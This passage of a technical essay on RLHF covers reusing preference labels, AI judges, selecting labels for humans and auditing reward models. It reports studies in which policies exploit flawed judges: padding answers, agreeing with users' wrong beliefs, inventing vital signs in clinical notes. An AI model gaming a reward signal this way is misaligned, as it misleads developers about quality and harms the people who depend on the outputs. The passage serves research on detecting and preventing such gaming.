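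A second result shows that small updates to the reward model reduce a simplified version of this loss. Neither result shows that $S$ falls. Suppose the reward model scores the 300-word answer 3 points above the 120-word one, and an update widens the gap to 3.2. The scores, the loss and the update are the same for thorough and brisk readers. But the error shrinks from 1.5 to 1.3 for thorough readers, whose correct gap is 4.5, and grows from 7.5 to 7.7 for brisk readers, whose correct gap is −4.5.

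To support the lemma, the paper cites SAVE's small benchmark gain from letting the policy change during training. But the benchmarks use stored responses, so they do not measure whether errors on the policy's own responses rose or fell.

Policy training can still show a developer where to look for errors. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose which responses to label. The method, envelope sampling, draws responses from a policy optimised against an imperfect judge and gives extra weight to the rarer ones, which the judge's mistakes could make common.

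They tested it on a model that answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and optimising the model against it raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The researchers then replaced the judge's score with the correct one for every answer they had labelled. After 256 draws from the original model, the error rate was still above 33%, because almost all the draws were correct answers. After 256 draws from the envelope, it was 2.1%. Covering all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model.

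Better sampling made the labels far more useful, but every correction came from a label. Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model where the judge overrates $K$ different bad responses, fixing the judge takes on the order of $K\log K$ labels, however the developer chooses the samples.

That proof assumes that each label corrects only one response. If corrections generalise, a few labels can correct many responses. In a second experiment, a judge of clinical notes rewarded complete records, which encouraged the policy to invent vital signs. The researchers used eight labelled notes to rewrite the judge's instructions. When the eight labelled notes came from the original model, 19.8% of the trained policy's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, compared with 1.0% when the labelled notes came from the envelope.

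### Information from task outcomes

Outside information can come from programs as well as from people comparing responses. When a policy operates a computer or writes code, a program can often check whether it succeeded. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks to train a policy and a reward model together.

The reward model judges each step of a task $m$ times, giving +1 for progress and −1 for a mistake. The task's outcome $O$ is +1 for success and −1 for failure. With the default settings, the combined verdict on a step is

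$$R = O + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j,$$

where $S_j$ is the $j$th judgement. The reward model receives $R \cdot S_j$ for that judgement, so it learns to make judgements with the same sign as $R$.

Suppose the policy fails a task, and the reward model's three judgements of one step are +1, +1 and −1. Their average is 0.33, so $R = -0.67$. Each favourable judgement gets −0.67 and the unfavourable one gets +0.67. If $R$ did not depend on the outcome, it would be +0.33 and training would reinforce the majority judgement. But if all three judgements are +1, $R$ is zero and the reward model learns nothing from the step.

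Training the reward model this way on a text-based household game raised its accuracy from 47.0% to 52.4% at judging steps and from 59.6% to 61.1% at predicting outcomes. The policy's success rate on familiar kinds of task was 55.6%, compared with 51.1% when the reward model stayed fixed. Adjusting task difficulty brought further gains. A stronger language model labelled the individual steps, so the outcome figures are more trustworthy.

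The balance between the two sources affects the reward model's accuracy. Making the model's own judgements count four times as much raised accuracy on steps from 55.5% to 57.4% but lowered accuracy on outcomes from 62.4% to 60.2%.

*RLAnything* also reports that the policy learned better from the trained reward model alone than from outcomes alone. The outcomes were still needed, because the reward model had learned from them. They also require human work, since people usually write the scripts that check computer tasks. One script can check thousands of attempts, which costs much less than labelling each one, but it can only check what its writer thought to specify. A script can confirm that a program runs or a file is in the right folder, but not how many readers are brisk.

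### Why overoptimisation is hard to detect

A developer who tries reuse and plans to switch to human labels once the policy starts to get worse would have difficulty noticing when that happens. Casper and colleagues observe that overoptimisation is hard to detect during training without a labelled test set from the region the policy is exploring.

In the two-group example, the usual measurements are the same whether 20% or 80% of readers are thorough. In both cases, the reward rises, the KL divergence grows and the reward model's accuracy on old test comparisons does not change. Those comparisons contain no long answers, so they cannot reveal the reward model's mistakes about long answers.

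Some warning signs need no new labels. Casper and colleagues suggest measuring how far the policy has moved, or training several reward models and watching for disagreement. Both can show that the scores have become less certain, but not whether they are too high. Reward models trained on the same short answers may also agree with one another because they have all learned to reward length.

Patterns in the policy's hidden states are another possible warning sign, but Huang and colleagues needed a person to say which patterns were bad. Hidden states might help find more cases of a known problem, though a new pattern could equally be an improvement.

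Waiting also makes errors harder to fix. As training goes on, the policy produces more responses with features the reward model overrates and stops producing those with features it underrates. Eventually, its samples include no better responses to compare with the overrated ones. A developer who plans to rely on reuse should therefore keep older versions of the policy and a small budget for human audits.

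### What simulated labellers leave out

Almost all the evidence that reuse works comes from experiments with simulated labellers, in which a gold model scores every response by the same fixed standard.

Using a fixed gold model in place of human labellers favours reuse, because old labels never go out of date. People's preferences depend on context and change over time. A reader who was impressed by a chatbot's long answers in the first month may be tired of them by the sixth. Reweighting assumes that people would still judge the old pairs the same way, an assumption that always holds with a fixed gold model. A single gold model also behaves like one reader, so it cannot reproduce disagreement between two groups of readers.

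Researchers can add random errors to simulated labels, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* varies the amount of this noise. But people often make the same errors as each other. Casper and colleagues describe a study in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They also warn that confident but wrong answers can win approval. The mathematics experiments showed that errors in the same direction do far more damage than random ones.

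Human error also affects fresh comparisons. A simulated labeller makes new labels look faster to collect and more reliable than they are, so leaving out human error does not necessarily favour reuse.

The researchers acknowledge some of these gaps. *The Flip Side of RLHF* calls for studies with people, especially on culturally sensitive or highly subjective requests. Dandapanthula and colleagues used a language model to judge their clinical notes because they could not get physicians to review thousands of them.

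## Combining AI labels with a small number of human labels

Reuse cannot show what people think of the policy's new responses, but a developer can find out without paying people to label all of them. A separate language model can supply most of the labels. People can then label the comparisons that are hard for this model, those likely to improve the reward model most, or a random sample to test whether the reward model still works.

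### AI judges

An AI judge reads two responses and picks the better one. Unlike a self-label, its choice adds information from outside the training run, because the judge did not learn from the old comparisons and need not share the reward model's mistakes. Lambert puts the price of an AI label at less than $0.01 in 2026, compared with $1 or more for a human one. AI labels for 50,000 comparisons of the current policy's samples would therefore cost under $500.

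Machine judgements match people's about as often as people match one another. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) scored responses automatically, and people preferred the higher-scoring response in about 68% of 5,200 pairs. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the right response in 74.7% of pairs from Anthropic's assistant data and 78.8% of pairs of Reddit summaries, though their standard of correctness was partly machine-made, as explained below. The two researchers in Banerjee and colleagues' study agreed with each other on 60% or 80% of pairs, depending on the task. GPT-4o is an old model, so current judges probably do better.

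Human and AI labels of similar accuracy are not interchangeable, because their errors differ. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI preference data have low noise and high bias. By the earlier formula, an AI label that is right 74.7% of the time carries 0.18 bits of information, so at one cent per label a bit costs about 5 cents. A $1 human label that is right 70% of the time costs $8.40 per bit. AI labels would be over 150 times cheaper per bit only if their errors were independent. Xu and colleagues describe AI judges' preference for long answers as well documented. A judge with that preference would choose the padded kettle answer every time, so more labels from it would not correct the error. Lambert adds that judges tend to favour their own responses over other models', which matters if the judge and the policy come from the same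 model family.

Fresh AI labels can cause overoptimisation. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small policies with DPO on new samples that an AI judge labelled throughout training. When the judge was DeBERTa, a much smaller model, policies often won over 90% of comparisons with their starting point, as scored by DeBERTa itself, but some of them lost more than 10 points on general benchmarks. With stronger judges, win rates were lower and benchmark scores fell less. Newer samples therefore don't help much if the judge is easy to exploit.

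A judge's instructions can also become less useful as the policy changes. Some developers give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for the prompt. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained one model to write both responses and rubrics, and tested it on 100 fixed prompts. Up to step 800, 27% to 32% of the prompts had responses that all scored the same, and at step 1,000 the share was 44%. A policy learns nothing from such prompts.

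Their remedy stores pairs of varied responses that the old rubric scored almost equally, then rewards the model for writing rubrics that widen the gap between the two scores. This beat the strongest fixed-schedule method on all eight benchmark tasks. However, it penalises any new rubric that reverses the old ranking, so, like self-labelling, it can strengthen existing errors.

Lambert reports that academic studies often find AI preference data as good as human data, yet leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. It is unclear why. Human data may allow finer control over a model's behaviour in real products, but no one has published a study of this. Lambert recommends that newcomers start with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human labels eventually.

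### Sending the hard comparisons to people

Lambert describes later research as favouring a division of labour, in which people label a set of challenging comparisons and AI labels the rest. The difficulty is finding the challenging ones without labelling everything first. Xu and colleagues use a reward model's own training data for this:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following a written description of the task and the criteria.
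2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and use it to score the same pairs.
3. They sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. Strong agreement suggests an easy pair. Weak agreement or disagreement suggests a hard pair or a wrong label.
4. They reverse the labels with which the reward model disagrees most, and people label the pairs just above those.
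5. The next reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated four times, and from the AI labels that look most reliable. The process then returns to step 3.

The researchers ran this on a quarter of each dataset, adding human labels for 4% of that quarter in each round. They then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset. With human labels for 6% of the full assistant dataset, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. With 7% of the summary dataset, it reached 88.0%, compared with 78.8%. That is about 9,700 human labels for the 161,000 training pairs in the assistant data and 6,500 for the 93,000 pairs in the summary data. At $1 to $10 each, the assistant labels would cost $9,700 to $97,000, compared with $161,000 to $1.6 million for labelling all the pairs in that dataset.

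Choosing the pairs mattered. With the same number of human labels on the assistant data, the method gained 15.9 times as much accuracy over GPT-4o as random selection did, and 5.3 times as much on summaries. The researchers also trained policies with DPO on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their responses with the supervised model's:

| Labels | Win rate, assistant data | Win rate, summaries |
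|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, original labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human, after machine correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The last two rows reveal a weakness in the experiment, which collected no new human labels. The researchers trained a reward model on the public human labels, then reversed the labels it disagreed with (25% of the assistant data and 20% of the summaries). They used the result as the "human" answers throughout because the original labels contain many mistakes and the corrected ones produced better policies. But the corrections also made the labels easier for a reward model to learn, so real annotators would probably not bring accuracy up to 89.6% as cheaply.

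Another of their tests supports the argument of the previous section. Starting from GPT-4o mini's labels, they ran five rounds with no human labels, using only the reward model to clean its training data. Accuracy on the assistant data rose from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% when they added human labels in each round. When they added the human labels but did not repeat them or drop doubtful AI labels, accuracy was only 75.8%, because the AI errors still outnumbered the corrections.

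The method could also be applied to an out-of-date reward model, with pairs of the current policy's samples in place of the public data, though Xu and colleagues did not test it on a changing policy. It would mainly miss errors that the judge makes consistently. If GPT-4o nearly always prefers longer answers, the reward model learns that rule well, and its scores agree strongly with the label on the padded kettle answer. The pair then looks easy, so no person sees it. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a few of the apparently easy pairs, fewer than 0.1% of the dataset, before the first round. If people disagree with those labels, the developer rewrites the judge's instructions.

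Human labels can also serve as examples for the language models that label new pairs. In the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues tested the current reward model on human-labelled pairs and retrieved similar unlabelled pairs, taking more where the model did worse. If the model gave the human-preferred answer a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, they retrieved eight pairs. Otherwise they retrieved $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which gives four pairs at a probability of 0.6 and one at 0.9. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, using prompts that included similar human-labelled examples.

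Liu and colleagues measured what each part contributed in the first of their eight rounds. Filtering public data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be due to chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI judges human-labelled examples added 0.9 points over plain AI labelling. This gain is smaller than the one from human filtering, but a developer can apply the method to millions of pairs without hiring anyone.

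The gain from human labels depended on how annotators worked. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on the task and on what a good answer needed. It rose by 3.2 points when they also had search engines and AI assistants, under a strict procedure that left the final decision to the annotator. Differences between the three groups of pairs could account for up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may not be real. Much of the value of human labels may therefore depend on giving annotators the time and tools to check an answer.

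### Buying the labels that teach the most

A developer can correct an AI judge's labels by having people label the pairs that are hard for the judge. A developer who buys only human labels can instead choose the pairs on which the reward model is most uncertain. The reward model's predicted probability is a poor measure of this uncertainty, because a prediction of 50% can mean either that people are evenly split or that the model has not learned which response they prefer.

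Asghari and colleagues distinguish evenly matched responses from those the reward model is unsure about by adding 100 small networks to the model, each with different random starting values. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, and the system sends the labeller the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most. If all 100 predict an even split, the variation is zero and the system chooses another pair. If half predict a 90% chance that the first response is preferred and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the standard deviation is 40 points, and a label would show which half is right. In one example, the prompt asked whether a text about drinking water was positive or negative. The least useful pair to label was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral."

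With fewer than 20,000 labels, this system matched a policy trained on 200,000 labels, all collected in advance. At $1 to $10 per label, that would save about $180,000 to $1.8 million. The paper also projects a thousandfold reduction in labels at a million labels by extrapolating from fitted curves. The tenfold reduction comes from the whole system, including continuous updates to both models, so choosing pairs accounts for only part of it. The labels were also simulated and arrived without delay.

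Several other studies have found ways to use less labelled data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat standard datasets with as little as one sixth of the labelled data by choosing pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) instead recommends moderate differences, spread across many kinds of response, so the studies disagree about which pairs are best.

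Selecting which pairs to label does not always help. Oh and colleagues compared random pairs with a method that picks prompts on which the policy is uncertain, then the pairs with the largest score gaps. On helpfulness, harmlessness and general instructions, selection did not consistently improve win rates and took about 20 times as long per update. They suggest that samples from the current policy are already so relevant that random choice works well. Selection did protect one model, Gemma 2B, from occasional collapse. They tested only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. *ActiveDPO* (2025) reports that an earlier method of this kind worked well on a Gemma model but did worse than random choice on Llama 2.

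The extra computing time for selection matters less when labels are expensive. It makes little sense if it costs more than a one-cent AI label, but it could be worthwhile for a $10 expert label.

Nearly all of these experiments used simulated labels. The one test with real people is in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which compared several selection methods on control tasks. Selection often helped with simulated labels, but with labels from a crowd of real annotators, none of the methods did better with selection than with random pairs. When annotators disagree with one another, a surprising label may reflect the annotator more than the pair.

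Drawing both responses from the current policy also has a deeper problem. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) illustrates it with three possible responses, one with a true reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. These rewards are unknown to the system. Many exploration methods favour responses that might be good, so the policy concentrates on the two bad ones, whose value relative to the good one is uncertain. The labeller then repeatedly compares the two bad responses with each other, which never reduces that uncertainty.

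Li and Yan prove that one such method has at least a 16% chance of staying stuck for up to $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ comparisons, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. With $r_{\max}=1$ and the KL penalty of 0.05 used earlier, that is about 240 million comparisons. Always comparing with the original model can also fail, because once the new responses are clearly better, they always win and the label adds no information. Li and Yan propose comparing one response from the current policy with one from the previous version. Their proof covers a simple setting with a fixed list of responses, and they ran no experiments, but their advice matches Meta's practice for Llama 2.

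### Repairing a reward with a few comparisons

A reward model that is wrong in one respect may still be right about most things, so a developer could keep it and learn only a correction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does this for hand-written reward functions. The method trains a policy on the current reward, collects comparisons between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, and learns a correction $g$ to add to the original reward. It then trains the policy again and repeats the process.

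The comparisons alone do not determine the correction. In the kettle example, the reward model gives the 300-word answer 7.5 points and the 120-word answer 3. If people prefer the shorter answer, the correction could add 6 points to its score or take 6 points from the longer one's. Either change makes the reward model predict that 82% of people will prefer the shorter answer. But if the correction only raises the 120-word answer to 9 points, a 400-word answer with 10 points still scores higher. Lowering the padded 300-word answer's score is more likely to lower the scores of other padded answers too.

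The training loss therefore favours lowering bad behaviour and leaving the rest alone:

$$L = L_{\text{pair}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{agree}}\big[g(y_w)^2 + g(y_l)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{disagree}}\, g(y_w)^2.$$

$L_{\text{pair}}$ is the usual loss on comparisons. The second term penalises any correction on pairs that the original reward already ranks as people do. The third term applies to pairs it ranks wrongly, and penalises only changes to the preferred behaviour's reward, so the other behaviour's reward can still be lowered. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink over time, so enough comparisons can outweigh both assumptions.

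The researchers tested the method on four control tasks: setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin, directing self-driving cars and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. After two corrections, it did better than every alternative on three of the tasks and matched ordinary RLHF, which learns a reward from scratch, on the self-driving car task. By the end, it matched or beat all the alternatives on every task. Replacing its loss with the standard one made the results worse and much less stable. Even a reference policy with random settings worked.

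These results are promising for anyone with a partly broken reward model, but they come from simulated labels, with three seeds per task and no language tasks. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse again. The approach should suit an error that a developer can describe and that appears in many responses, such as padding. It is less useful if the reward model has many unrelated errors, since each needs its own comparisons.

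### Checking a reused reward model

Even a developer who relies entirely on reuse can afford to test the result. For an audit, the developer draws random prompts, generates two responses to each and asks people which is better without showing them the scores. The share of pairs on which the reward model and the person agree estimates how well the reward model predicts people's choices now. To estimate a share $p$ to within a margin $m$ at 95% confidence takes

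$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

independent comparisons. The number is highest at $p = 0.5$, where a margin of 5 points requires about 384.

| Margin of error | Comparisons | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 96 | $96 | $960 |
| 5 points | 384 | $384 | $3,840 |
| 3 points | 1,067 | $1,067 | $10,670 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | $9,604 | $96,040 |

At five minutes each, 384 comparisons take 32 hours of work, or half a day for eight people. Two audits of this size, one before and one after a period of training, have more than an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 70% to 60%.

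A reward model's agreement with annotators differs from its accuracy because annotators make mistakes too. If annotators are right 70% of the time and a reward model is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, they agree on only 62% of pairs. At that annotator accuracy, the 5-point margin on agreement becomes a 12.5-point margin on the reward model's accuracy. It also helps to check the reward model's most confident predictions separately. If it predicts a 99% preference on each of 100 pairs, people should disagree with it about once. Twenty disagreements would be a clear warning, whatever the overall average.

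The pairs must be a random sample, because pairs that a developer picked for being hard would make the reward model look worse than it is. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) offers a compromise in which each pair has its own probability of being labeled by a person, higher for informative pairs and lower for expensive ones, but never zero. The developer knows these probabilities, so an audit can correct for them by weighting each label by one divided by its pair's probability. Labels used in an audit can go into training afterwards, but the next audit then needs new ones.

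AI labels can make an audit slightly more precise. *Metric Match* (2026) describes prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human judgements to correct a large set of machine judgements. Suppose an AI judge prefers the new policy's response to the old one's in 62% of 20,000 pairs. On 400 random pairs that people also label, the judge prefers the new policy in 63% and people prefer it in 55%. The judge is 8 points too favourable, so the corrected estimate is 54%. If the judge and the people disagree on 20% of individual pairs, the margin of error is about 4.3 points, compared with 4.9 for the human labels alone. If they disagree on 25%, as GPT-4o did with Xu and colleagues' reference labels on the assistant data, nearly all of this advantage disappears.

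A small audit can also test whether an AI judge is fit to replace annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) has several people label the same examples, leaves out each person in turn, and checks whether the judge's labels or that person's are closer to the others'. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

An average over 384 pairs gives little information about small groups of prompts. If 5% of the prompts are about code, the audit contains about 19 of them, and the margin of error for code is over 20 percentage points. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) addresses this by dividing its audit of AI-labelled comparisons by type of task. For refusals of unsafe requests, two people judged 51 pairs and reached a kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This figure appears to measure how well the two people agreed with each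 other, so it doesn't establish that the AI labels were right. With 51 pairs, the margin of error on a simple agreement rate could also be as large as 14 percentage points.

A small random audit will probably miss rare failures. If the reward model makes a dangerous mistake on one comparison in 1,000, an audit of 384 comparisons has only a 32% chance of including at least one such mistake, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 comparisons. An audit of 384 that finds no such mistakes is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.8%. A failure that is rare now may also become common as training continues. A developer who worries about a particular failure should search for it directly, for example among the highest-scoring responses, and keep those results separate from the random sample.

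Collecting more labels does not correct errors that the labellers share. If most annotators accept a confident but false answer, a reward model that also accepts it will score well in the audit, and an AI judge that accepts it will pass the annotator test. Experts can expose these errors by checking a second, smaller sample with search tools, though each comparison costs more. Some audit pairs should also include an older policy's answer, to reveal faults that the current samples share.
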